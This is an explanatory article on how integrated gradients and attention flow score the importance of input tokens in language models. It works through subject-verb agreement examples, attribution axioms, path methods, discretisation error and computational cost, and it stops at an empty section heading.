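# Integrated gradients and attention flow as ways to find the input tokens that matter to a language model

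## What does it mean for an input token to be critical?

Integrated gradients and attention flow are two methods for estimating how much each part of an input text contributed to a language model's output. Both give a score to each token, a word or piece of a word that the model processes as a unit. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients for neural networks in general and tried the method on image, text and chemistry models. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed attention flow specifically for the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models.

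People use these scores to find the tokens that were critical to an output. "Critical" can mean at least three things, and a token can be critical in one sense and irrelevant in another. To see why, we need a rough picture of how the model turns text into a prediction.

### From text to prediction

A language model first splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens for its models and an average of 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English, so common words usually have their own token and rarer ones are split into several. Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a vector of numbers learned in training, and the model does the rest of its computation on these vectors. In the smallest Llama 3 model, which has 8 billion parameters, each vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers.

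A layer does two jobs. The first is attention, which moves information between positions in the text. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the arithmetic. Each layer contains several attention heads. For a position $i$, a head compares the vector there with the vector at every position $j$ up to and including $i$, using learned matrices, and gets one number per comparison. It then applies the softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to one. The resulting weight $a_{ij}$ is the share in which position $i$ draws on position $j$, and the table of all these weights is the attention matrix. Leaving out a normalisation step, the vector at position $i$ changes like this:

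$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_{h}\sum_{j \le i} a^{h}_{ij}\, x_j W^{h}$$

Here $h$ indexes the attention heads, and $W^h$ is a learned matrix that transforms the vector from position $j$ before the sum. The separate $x_i$ on the right-hand side is the residual connection. The layer adds its result to the old vector instead of overwriting it, so the content at each position also passes to the next layer.

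A feed-forward network does the second job by transforming the vector at each position separately and adding the result back in the same way. Nothing passes between positions in this step, so information about one token can reach another token's position only through attention.

After one layer, the vector at a token's position already contains some information from the tokens before it, and after ten layers it contains much more. A large attention weight on a position in a later layer is therefore weak evidence that the token originally at that position is important. Abnar and Zuidema set out to correct for this mixing.

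After the last layer, the model takes the vector at the final position and multiplies it by one more matrix, which gives a number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. A softmax turns them into probabilities for the next token:

$$p_w = \frac{e^{\ell_w}}{\sum_v e^{\ell_v}}$$

The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) reports probabilities of 0.51 for "is" and 0.06 for "are" after the text "The key next to the cabinets". The ratio is 8.5, so the logit of "is" was about 2.1 higher than the logit of "are".

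### A sentence with a right answer

Phrases of this kind are popular test cases because grammar determines which word should matter. After "the key to the cabinets", the verb has to agree with "key", even though "cabinets" is nearer and has the opposite number. Linguists call a noun like "cabinets" an attractor, because both people and language models sometimes make the verb agree with it. Abnar and Zuidema used a collection of sentences that goes back to *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016). That paper studied an older type of network and found that some models did worse than chance on sentences with attractors, which means the attractors pushed them toward the wrong verb form.

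Transformers cope better but are still affected. In *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) tested eleven of them on sentences such as "The slogan on the poster(s) unsurprisingly was/were designed". They measured surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to a word. Surprisal averaged 5.5 bits for grammatical verbs and 11.3 bits for ungrammatical ones, so the models distinguish the two. But when the subject was singular, changing "poster" to "posters" lowered the surprisal of the wrong verb, "were", by 2.4 bits, making it roughly five times as probable. This effect appeared in all eleven models.

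Schiffman tested six models of between 124 million and 32 billion parameters on prompts that pair a subject with an attractor of opposite number, some deliberately ungrammatical. He measured how often a prompt with a plural subject gets a higher score for plural verbs than a prompt with a singular subject does. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect result is 1. GPT-2 Medium reached 0.934, while the much larger Llama 3.1 8B reached only 0.808.

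An attribution method should identify the token that determined the verb in this model, even if that token is grammatically the wrong one. A high score for "cabinets" could therefore mean that the method failed or that the model really used "cabinets", and we can't tell which from grammar alone.

### One score to explain

An attribution is a score for each input token that states its contribution to one chosen output of the model. It depends on three things, which we can write as

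$$A(f, x, s) = (a_1, \ldots, a_n)$$

where $f$ is the model, $x$ the input of $n$ tokens, and $s$ the target score, the single number that we want to explain. Sundararajan and colleagues add a baseline, a neutral input to compare against. Their reason is that when we blame something for an outcome, we implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without it.

Methods that work on embeddings start with far more than $n$ numbers. If "the key to the cabinets" makes five tokens, the Llama model above receives 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 input values, and a gradient method produces a result for each of them. The method must therefore include a way to combine the 4,096 results for each token into one, for instance by adding them up or by taking the length of the vector they form.

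The target score needs more care than it usually gets. A language model outputs a logit for every token in its vocabulary, so the question "why this output?" doesn't specify which number to explain. Common choices are the logit or probability of the model's top-ranked token. Another option is a contrastive target, which scores one candidate token against another, such as the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are". Schiffman pools two tenses, using the logits of "are" and "were" minus those of "is" and "was".

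The choice of target score can change whether a token counts as critical. In the experiment by von der Malsburg and Padó, making the attractor plural had a large effect on the probability of "were" after a singular subject, but they found no consistent effect across the models on the probability of "was" after the same words. So "posters" is critical when the target score is the probability of "were" and hardly critical when it is the probability of "was", although the models and the text are the same.

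The question becomes practical when a model writes "The key to the cabinets are". Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, treats this as a debugging exercise in which one explains the "are" and checks whether "cabinets" gets a high score. The natural target is the difference between the logits of "are" and "is", because the logit of "are" alone also reflects every reason for a verb to come next, and most of those have nothing to do with grammatical number.

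### Removal, sensitivity and reach

The most direct sense of "critical" is that the output changes when the token goes away. Measuring this is called ablation: remove the token or replace it with something else, run the model again, and record the change in the target score. With $x_{\setminus i}$ for the altered input, the score of token $i$ is

$$a_i = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus i})$$

Changing a token and measuring the effect on the output is easy to understand and needs no access to the model's internals. But deleting "key" from "the key to the cabinets" leaves the ungrammatical "the to the cabinets", and part of the change in output may be the model responding to the broken grammar. Abnar and Zuidema replaced the word with a placeholder for an unknown word, which keeps the other tokens in place but still gives the model an odd text. Swapping "key" for "keys" gives a normal sentence, but it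 tests only the number of the noun, not the rest of its meaning.

Ablation can also miss tokens that carry the same information. In "those keys", both words mark the plural. If either is removed, the other may be enough to keep the verb plural, and both tokens then score near zero even though the model relied on the information they share. Redundant tokens are therefore an exception to the usual inference, described by Ferrando and colleagues, that a token had no influence if ablating it leaves the logit or probability unchanged.

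A gradient instead measures how fast the target score changes when we change a token's embedding slightly. For token $i$, it is the vector of slopes $\partial s / \partial x_i$, with one slope for each entry of the embedding. The length of this vector measures how sensitive the score is to the token. A variant called gradient times input multiplies each slope by the corresponding embedding entry and adds up the products, which gives a signed score. One backward pass computes the gradients for all tokens, whereas ablation needs a new run for each token.

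Because the nudge is small, the result can be misleading. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, but setting the input to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. A token in the same situation would be critical by ablation but irrelevant by its gradient. Also, a slightly shifted embedding of "key" is generally not the embedding of any token, so the gradient describes the model's response to inputs it never gets in normal use.

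Integrated gradients are meant to keep the convenience of gradients while also comparing a token's presence with its absence. The method adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the real input, so it counts earlier changes in the output even if the output is flat near the real input.

In the remaining sense, a token is critical if information from it reached the position where the model makes its prediction. Attention flow uses this sense. It treats the attention weights as the capacities of a network of pipes and computes how much could pass from each token to the output, without altering the input or taking a derivative.

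Information from a token can reach the output without the token being critical to the prediction. Softmax attention weights are never exactly zero, so every earlier token has some route to the last position, and only the amount of information that arrives can separate "key" from "the". That information may also be irrelevant to the prediction being explained. A model that continues "the key to the cabinets" may need "cabinets" to predict "locked" or "kitchen" later in the sentence, while the choice between "is" and "are" depends on "key" alone. A generative model makes its prediction at the position of the last token, which here is "cabinets", so the residual connection carries that word's content to the output even without attention.

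Attention flow also does not fit the definition of attribution above, because it does not use the target score $s$. Attention weights do not depend on which output token we ask about, so once the output position is fixed, attention flow gives the same scores for "is", for "are" and for the difference between them. It therefore cannot by itself explain why the model favoured one verb over the other.

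### Which model?

The definition also needs to specify the model $f$. An architecture fixes the sequence of operations, and the parameters are the numbers in all the learned matrices. Each training step changes the parameters, so "the model" is a different function after each step. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at one point in training.

The files that developers save during training usually hold more than the parameter values. For an example model with 166.7 billion parameters, *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) lists 621 GiB of parameter values and twice that amount for two running averages that the training algorithm needs to resume. Those averages track gradients of the training error with respect to the parameters, whereas attribution uses gradients with respect to the input embeddings. Attribution needs only the parameter values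 and keeps them fixed throughout.

Most developers who release a model publish only its final parameters. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, also released all the intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can check which tokens are critical at many points in training. These tokens can change as the model learns. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, found that small models at first favoured "is" over "are" almost regardless of the sentence, then matched the verb to the nearest noun, and only later improved on all types of sentence. For a checkpoint from that middle period, a high score for "cabinets", the nearest noun, would probably be correct.

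## How do integrated gradients divide a prediction among tokens?

In the earlier example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, with a baseline of 0 and a real input of 2, $x$ should get credit for the whole rise in the output from 0 to 1, because nothing else changed. But the gradient and gradient times input both give it zero. This problem is usually called gradient saturation. The output depends on the input over some range, but the real input lies beyond that range, where small changes don't affect the output.

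Language models saturate too. If the target score is a token's probability $p$, its slope with respect to that token's logit is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.001 at $p = 0.999$. In a choice between two words, this shrinks the gradients of all input tokens by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change. Saturation inside the network is worse because it can affect some tokens and not others. If an attention head already puts 0.999 of its weight on "key", a small change in the embedding of "key" will hardly change that weight. The gradient therefore leaves out much of the contribution "key" made to the attention weight.

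*GrAInS* (2025), a method that finds influential tokens in order to steer a model's output, lists saturation among the weaknesses of plain gradients. In its tests, integrated gradients performed better than plain gradients and a variant that averages the gradients at noisy copies of the input.

### Averaging the slope along a line

Integrated gradients average the slope at many points between the baseline and the input, then multiply that average by the distance between the two. For $f$, the slope is 1 over the first half of the way from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which equals the rise in the output.

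With many inputs the idea is the same. Write $F$ for the target score as a function of all the input values, $x$ for the real input and $x'$ for the baseline. The score of input value $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ lies on the straight line from the baseline to the input. At $\alpha = 0$ it is the baseline, at $\alpha = 1$ it is the real input, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ every input value is halfway between the two. The partial derivative is the rate at which the target score changes at that point when only value $i$ changes. The integral averages this rate over the whole line, and the factor in front is the difference between value $i$ in the input and in the baseline. The score for value $i$ is the product of the two, so it has the same units as the target score.

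Gradient times input has the same form, but it uses the slope at the real input instead of the average slope along the line, and it measures distance from zero instead of from the baseline. Integrated gradients always give a score of zero to an input value that matches the baseline, however much the model relies on it.

### Why the scores add up

Integrated gradients have a property called completeness: the scores add up to the target score at the input minus the target score at the baseline. The proof is short. Let $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the target score at a given point on the line. By the chain rule,

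$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - x'_i)$$

Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. On the right, each term of the sum becomes $\mathrm{IG}_i$. On the left, the fundamental theorem of calculus gives $g(1) - g(0)$, so

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

After Schiffman's prompt "The key next to the cabinets", the logit of "is" was about 2.1 higher than that of "are". If that difference were 0.4 (a made-up figure) on the baseline, the scores of all the tokens would have to add up to 1.7. Many divisions add up to 1.7, and Sundararajan and colleagues use further axioms to choose among them.

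The fundamental theorem needs a stronger condition on $F$ than the one in the 2017 paper, which requires only that $F$ be continuous, and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, give the Cantor staircase as a counterexample. This continuous function rises from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrated gradients would give a score of 0 for a rise of 1. They also give an example closer to real networks, $\max(x, y)$, which has no partial derivatives anywhere on the line $x = y$, so the integral is undefined for a path along that line.

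The corrected proof assumes that $F$ is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input, and that $F$ is differentiable at almost every point of the path. Ordinary ReLU networks meet the first condition. They fail the second only if the path runs along a kink instead of crossing it, which would usually happen only by coincidence.

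### An example with two inputs

Suppose the target score is $F = x_1 + x_1x_2$, with input $(1, 2)$ and baseline $(0, 0)$. The score is 3 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so integrated gradients divide a total of 3 between $x_1$ and $x_2$. The value of $x_2$ affects the score only if $x_1$ is nonzero, roughly as "very" matters only if an adjective follows.

The slopes are $\partial F/\partial x_1 = 1 + x_2$ and $\partial F/\partial x_2 = x_1$. On the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,2)$, the point at $\alpha$ is $(\alpha, 2\alpha)$, so

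$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 1\cdot\int_0^1 (1 + 2\alpha)\,d\alpha = 2, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = 2\cdot\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = 1$$

These add up to 3, as they should. Gradient times input uses the slopes at $(1,2)$, which are 3 and 1. Multiplying them by the input values gives scores of 3 and 2, which add up to 5.

The difference comes from the product term $x_1x_2$, which is worth 2 at the input. Gradient times input assigns the full 2 to each input, counting it twice, while integrated gradients assign 1 to each. Ablation also counts the term twice. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output from 3 to 0, and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it from 3 to 1, so the ablation scores are also 3 and 2. These scores correctly measure the effect of removing one input, but they can't serve as shares of the output.

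### The procedure for a language model

For a prompt of $n$ tokens, with embeddings of $d$ entries each, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Choose the target score and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest all-zero embeddings for text.
2. Look up the embeddings of the real tokens. This gives a table $X$ of $n \times d$ numbers, and the baseline $X'$ is a table of the same size.
3. Choose a number of steps $m$. For each $k$ from 1 to $m$, compute the interpolated table $X' + \frac{k}{m}(X - X')$.
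4. Feed each interpolated table to the model in place of the embeddings, compute the target score, and run a backward pass to get its gradient, which is again $n \times d$ numbers.
5. Average the $m$ gradients.
6. Multiply the average, entry by entry, by $X - X'$.
7. Add up the $d$ results for each token, which leaves one signed score per token.
8. Compare the sum of the scores with the target score at $X$ minus the target score at $X'$.

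The target has to be a single number because one backward pass gives the gradient of only one number. Differentiating the model's whole final vector would take one backward pass for each entry (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, *Jacobian Scopes*, 2026).

Step 7 can combine a token's $d$ contributions in two ways. Adding them up keeps the sign, so we can see whether "cabinets" pushed the model toward "are" or away from it. The resulting token scores still satisfy completeness, and they can be added over a phrase or a sentence. Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *XU-RS*, instead ranked tokens by the length of the vector of contributions, and used the signed sum only to check the arithmetic. The two scores can differ greatly. If a token has just two nonzero contributions, $+3$ and $-3$, its signed score is 0 but its length is about 4.2. Lengths are never negative, so they can't show that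 a token pushed the model away from the target, and they don't add up to the change in the target score.

### How many steps are enough?

The procedure replaces the integral with a sum, which introduces an error. For $F = x_1 + x_1x_2$ we can write the error down exactly. With $m$ steps, the first input gets $2 + 1/m$ and the second gets $1 + 1/m$:

| Steps | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Total |
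|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 1.25 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 2.05 | 1.05 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 2.01 | 1.01 | 3.02 |
| exact | 2 | 1 | 3 |

With one step and a zero baseline, integrated gradients always give the same scores as gradient times input, because the sum contains only the gradient at the real input.

The totals are too high because the sum uses the slope at the right-hand end of each interval, and the slopes in this example keep rising. If we used the midpoint of each interval, even one step would give exactly 2 and 1, because the slopes change at a constant rate along the line. The slopes in a language model don't change at a constant rate, so using midpoints usually reduces the error but leaves some.

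*Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate bound on the error for sums that use the left-hand end of each interval. Each interval contributes half the rate at which the slope is changing times the square of the interval's width, and the bound is the sum of these contributions. In our example it comes to $2/m$, which is exactly the error in the totals above, so doubling the number of steps only halves the error. According to the bound, the error comes from stretches where the gradient changes quickly, so the paper proposes spacing the points unevenly to make the bound as small as possible.

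Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to bring the sum of the scores within 5% of $F(x) - F(x')$. Their original advice to developers was to check the sum and add steps if it was off. Our example needs 14 steps to come within 5%. The check takes only one extra forward pass, on the baseline, because the last step already runs the model on the real input. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026), a paper on networks that process graphs, proves that the gap in this check equals the error in the numerical integral of the total.

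That proof covers only the total, so the individual scores can still be wrong. For $F = x_1 + x_1^2 - x_1x_2$ with input $(1,1)$ and baseline $(0,0)$, the exact scores are 1.5 and $-0.5$. A single step gives 2 and $-1$. Both scores are wrong, but they still add up to the correct total of 1, so the check passes. Achara and colleagues warn about such cancelling errors and recommend comparing the scores themselves at different numbers of steps.

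They also ran into the opposite problem, a stable ranking with a wrong sum. Their target score was a classifier's uncertainty about an answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the classifier used a language model with 3 billion parameters. At first they used a sampled variant of the method, which draws baselines and points on the line at random. On four constructed test cases, drawing more samples hardly changed the order of the tokens (the median rank correlation was 0.995), but the scores missed the difference they were supposed to add up to by a median of 0.065, above the tolerance of 0.01. With all-zero embeddings as the baseline, the median miss was 0.64, probably because current models rescale each vector to a standard length before every layer. The output can therefore change abruptly as the embeddings leave zero, and few of the sampled points fall in that short stretch.

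Ordinary integrated gradients with denser points solved the problem in all four cases when the baseline was a matched prompt without the decisive piece of information. The largest error in the sum was about 0.00001. For one case, a single explanation averaged over 128 different baselines took 73,216 gradient evaluations, with 512 points for most baselines and 2,048 for the five hardest. Four synthetic cases with an unusual target score are limited evidence about language models in general, but they suggest that 20 steps may be enough to identify the highest-scoring tokens. Interpreting the sizes of the scores calls for checking the sum and probably using more steps.

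Numerical precision can also affect the result. One integrated gradients calculation on a Llama model returned non-finite values in one 16-bit number format and finite values in another.

### The first uses on text

Sundararajan and colleagues tried the method on two text models in 2017, neither of them a transformer. One was a small classifier that read a question about a table and predicted whether the answer would be a number, a date, a piece of text, or yes or no. Engineers had previously done this with handwritten rules that looked for trigger phrases, and the researchers wanted to find new rules from the trained network. Many of the high-scoring phrases matched existing rules, such as "how many" for numbers, and "total number" was a new trigger for numbers. The scores also showed that the classifier mistakenly counted "charles" as evidence for a yes/no answer in a question about the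 basketball player Charles Oakley.

The other model was a translation system built from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. The researchers explained the probability of each output token separately, using a baseline that set all embeddings to zero except those of the start and end markers. When the model translated "good morning ladies and gentlemen" into German, "und" got most of its score from "and", and "morgen" got most of its score from "morning". The researchers used 100 to 1,000 steps because the model was so nonlinear.

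The evidence in these demonstrations was that the results looked sensible. That is easy to judge for translation, because anyone who knows both languages can see which words should match. The "charles" result is more interesting, because nobody would have guessed that token from the grammar of the question.

### What it costs on a current model

Integrated gradients with $m$ steps takes $m$ forward and $m$ backward passes over the whole prompt for each explanation, plus a forward pass on the baseline. Gradient times input takes one forward and one backward pass. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) reports times for both methods on film reviews. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, integrated gradients took 6.45 seconds per review and gradient times input took 0.63 seconds. With a Mistral model of similar size, they took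 9.05 and 0.80 seconds.

A few seconds per explanation is tolerable for a single prediction, but the time adds up when we want to explain all of a long answer. If we treat each output token as a separate target, as in the translation example, an answer of 5,000 tokens at 100 steps per token requires 500,000 forward and 500,000 backward passes. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) put the time for an output of that length at more than 10 hours, or at least 7 seconds per output token, which is in line with the times for the film reviews.

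Much of this computation is avoidable because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. We can use the sum of the log-probabilities of all 5,000 output tokens as one target score. This gives the same signed scores as adding up 5,000 separate runs and takes only 100 passes in each direction, but we lose the breakdown by output token. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a target of this kind for whole responses and also avoids the steps altogether. It runs the model once on the real prompt and once with the chosen tokens masked, then makes a single reverse pass in which the ratio of the observed changes replaces the slope. The scores still add up to the measured difference, although the rules for dividing it depend on the network's individual operations.

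Memory is harder to save, since a backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. The smallest Llama 3 has 32 layers and 4,096-entry vectors. At two bytes per entry, storing just one vector per token per layer takes 262,144 bytes per token. That is 26 GB for a prompt of 100,000 tokens, even if the software recomputes everything else as needed. A million tokens take 262 GB, and attention requires a hundred times as much arithmetic as it does for 100,000. We can run the steps one after another so that memory doesn't grow with $m$, but then the running time does. When Pan and colleagues tried integrated gradients on an 8-billion-parameter model, they ran out of memory on most of their long-context test samples, even with 400 GB of GPU memory.

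To save computation, researchers often use fewer steps or a faster method. *ABLE* (2026), which compares language models by their attributions, uses gradient times input in all its main experiments, partly because this method needs only one forward and one backward pass per sample. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) tried integrated gradients with five steps along the line to measure the influence of one reasoning step on another, and found that it improved only slightly on plain gradients while taking much more computation. But five steps is very few. In our two-input example, five right-endpoint steps would give a total of 3.4 instead of 3, so this result is weak evidence of how well integrated gradients would do with an accurate integral.

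## What do the axioms guarantee, and do they leave only one method?

A method that gives the whole total to the first token and zero to the rest satisfies completeness but is useless. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore added more axioms, or desirable properties, and argued that these lead to integrated gradients. Later researchers found gaps in that argument and closed most of them with extra assumptions. The axioms don't settle whether people can use the scores to answer the questions they have.

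### The axioms, and methods that break them

Sensitivity (a) requires that if the input differs from the baseline in only one value and the target score differs too, that value gets a nonzero score. The plain gradient breaks this axiom on the flat part of $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. The first-token method breaks it whenever only the second token differs from the baseline, so a complete method can violate sensitivity (a), although the 2017 paper treats completeness as the stronger property. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, add the missing condition that every value matching the baseline gets zero. Integrated gradients meet this condition, so the one value that differs must receive the whole total.

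Sensitivity (b), also known as the dummy axiom, gives a score of zero to any input that the function never uses. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows that a popular approach violates this axiom. The approach uses the Shapley value, which is a player's average marginal contribution to a group's payoff over all orders of joining. Here the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the expected output given the inputs revealed so far. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, where both inputs are 0 or 1 and always equal in the data, with each value equally likely. With neither input known, the expected output is 0.5. If we first learn that $x_2 = 1$, we can infer that $x_1 = 1$, so the expected output rises to 1 and $x_2$ is credited with the increase of 0.5. If we learn $x_1$ first, $x_2$ adds nothing. The average for $x_2$ is therefore 0.25, although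 $f$ ignores it. Janzing and colleagues avoid this by filling in the unknown inputs without regard to the known ones, which gives $x_2$ a score of zero.

Linearity means that if we add or subtract two target scores, we can add or subtract their attributions in the same way. With integrated gradients, a token's score for the difference between the logits of "is" and "are" equals its score for "is" minus its score for "are". Token scores that use the length of the contribution vector aren't linear. Suppose a token has two embedding entries, which contribute $(3, 0)$ to the logit of "is" and $(0, 4)$ to the logit of "are". The lengths are 3 and 4, and subtracting them gives $-1$. But the contributions to the difference between the logits are $(3, -4)$, which has length 5. Even with integrated gradients, we can't get the attributions for a probability by adding or subtracting those for the logits,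 because the softmax is not a linear function of the logits.

Symmetry preservation requires two variables to get equal scores if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in both the input and the baseline. A method can break this rule if it starts at the baseline, sets the variables to their real values one at a time, and credits each with the change in output. For $F = x_1x_2$ with input $(1,1)$ and baseline $(0,0)$, setting $x_1$ first leaves the output at 0, and then setting $x_2$ raises it to 1. The method therefore gives $x_1$ a score of 0 and $x_2$ a score of 1, even though the two are interchangeable.

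Gradient times input and ablation break completeness itself, as the earlier example $x_1 + x_1x_2$ showed.

### Two networks, one function

Under implementation invariance, two networks that return the same output for every input must get the same attributions. The 2017 paper tests this on a pair of small networks:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$
$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

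The two functions differ only in where they subtract the 1. When $x_1$ is below 1, both return 0, and otherwise their expressions are identical. Both return 1 at $(3, 1)$ and 0 at the baseline $(0,0)$.

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation pass the output score back through the network one layer at a time. They replace the slope of each unit with a "discrete gradient", the ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input over a long step, to avoid flat regions. We can apply DeepLIFT's basic rule to $f$ and $g$ by hand. In $f$, the argument of the outer ReLU goes from $-1$ at the baseline to 1 at the input, while its output goes from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 0.5. $x_1$ contributes 3 to the change in the argument and $x_2$ contributes $-1$, so multiplying by 0.5 gives scores of 1.5 and $-0.5$. In $g$, the argument and output of the outer ReLU both go from 0 to 1, so the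 ratio is 1. The inner ReLU on $x_1$ contributes 2 and the one on $x_2$ contributes $-1$, so the scores are 2 and $-1$.

| | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, $f$ or $g$ | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT, $f$ | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT, $g$ | 2 | −1 |

This can't happen with true slopes. By the chain rule, the slopes of the parts at a given point combine into the slope of the whole, however we cut the function into parts. Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the violation to the failure of the chain rule for discrete gradients. That is right in general, but their formula describes a single chain of functions, where the intermediate changes cancel and the rule holds. The rule fails only when a unit combines several inputs, like the outer ReLU here. The unit's ratio depends on the joint change in all its inputs, but DeepLIFT applies that ratio to each input separately.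 DeltaTrace, the faster method that also replaces slopes with ratios of changes, should have the same weakness.

Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as they pass back through a ReLU, has a different flaw on the same network $f$. With $x_1 = 3$, raising $x_2$ from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1. But the signal that reaches the ReLU on $x_2$ is negative, so the method gives $x_2$ a score of zero, which violates sensitivity (a).

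The argument for implementation invariance is that training might produce either of two networks that compute the same function, depending on its random starting point, and a user who cares about the predictions shouldn't see different explanations. Janzing and colleagues remark in a footnote that the axiom is pointless if we define attribution as a property of functions, since it then holds automatically. A drawback of the axiom is that scores that ignore the implementation can't show how a network computes its answer, let alone how training produced it.

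### Paths and shared costs

Integrated gradients belong to a larger family, the path methods. A path method moves from the baseline to the input along some route $\gamma(t)$ and credits each input value with the change in output due to its own movement:

$$A_i^{\gamma} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_i}\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt$$

Integrated gradients uses the straight-line path. Lerma and Lucas illustrate the choice of path with $F = x_1x_2$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The score of $x_1$ is the area under the path, and the score of $x_2$ is the area above it. The two areas fill the unit square, so the scores add up to 1 on any path that rises from corner to corner, but they are equal only if the path cuts the square in half. A path that changes $x_1$ first runs along the bottom edge and then up the right edge, so there is no area under it and $x_1$ scores 0.

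The mathematics comes from economics. Suppose several towns share a waterworks, and $F(x)$ is the cost of meeting their demands $x$. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published a rule for such problems in 1974. Under this rule, all demands grow from zero in proportion, and each town pays its own demand times the average marginal cost along the way. This is the formula for integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. Eric Friedman proved in 2004 that any cost-sharing rule with completeness, linearity and the dummy property is a path method or an average of path methods, where every path is monotone, meaning that no demand decreases along it.

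The 2017 paper bases its uniqueness claim on this theorem. It argues that path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness, and that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

### Who gets credit for a minimum?

The paper mentions another method that satisfies all the axioms, called Shapley–Shubik. It changes the inputs from their baseline to their real values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the credit over the orders. Each order is a path, so the result is an average of path methods. Averaging over all orders restores the symmetry that a single order breaks.

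Take $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with input $(1, 3)$ and baseline $(0, 0)$. On the straight line, the point at $\alpha$ is $(\alpha, 3\alpha)$. The smaller value is always $x_1$, so the slope is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$ all the way, and

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 1\cdot 1 = 1, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = 3\cdot 0 = 0$$

Shapley–Shubik averages over the two orders in which the inputs can change. If $x_1$ changes first, the minimum stays at 0 until $x_2$ changes, so $x_2$ gets an attribution of 1. In the other order, $x_1$ gets 1. Each input therefore gets an average of 0.5.

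Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective, and both can be defended. With $x_2$ at 3, only $x_1$ limits the output, and a small change in $x_2$ has no effect. But resetting $x_2$ to 0 would take the output from 1 to 0, so $x_2$ is critical by an ablation test even though integrated gradients give it no credit. Similarly, if a model needs two facts from a prompt to produce an answer, integrated gradients may credit only the fact that limited the output along the straight line from the baseline to the input.

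A small change in the input can also shift all the credit from one variable to the other. At $(1, 1.01)$ it all goes to $x_1$, and at $(1.01, 1)$ it all goes to $x_2$, while Shapley–Shubik gives equal shares at both points. Lundstrom and colleagues prove more generally that for networks with ReLU or max functions, there may be no fixed limit on how fast the scores change as the input changes. If the gradient changes at a limited rate, the scores do too.

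The objections to Shapley–Shubik are mainly practical. There are $n!$ orders for $n$ inputs, which is 120 for five tokens and about 3.6 million for ten. Many of the intermediate inputs also mix real and baseline values in ways the model never saw in training, and the 2017 paper speculates that this could distort the scores.

### Gaps in the uniqueness proof

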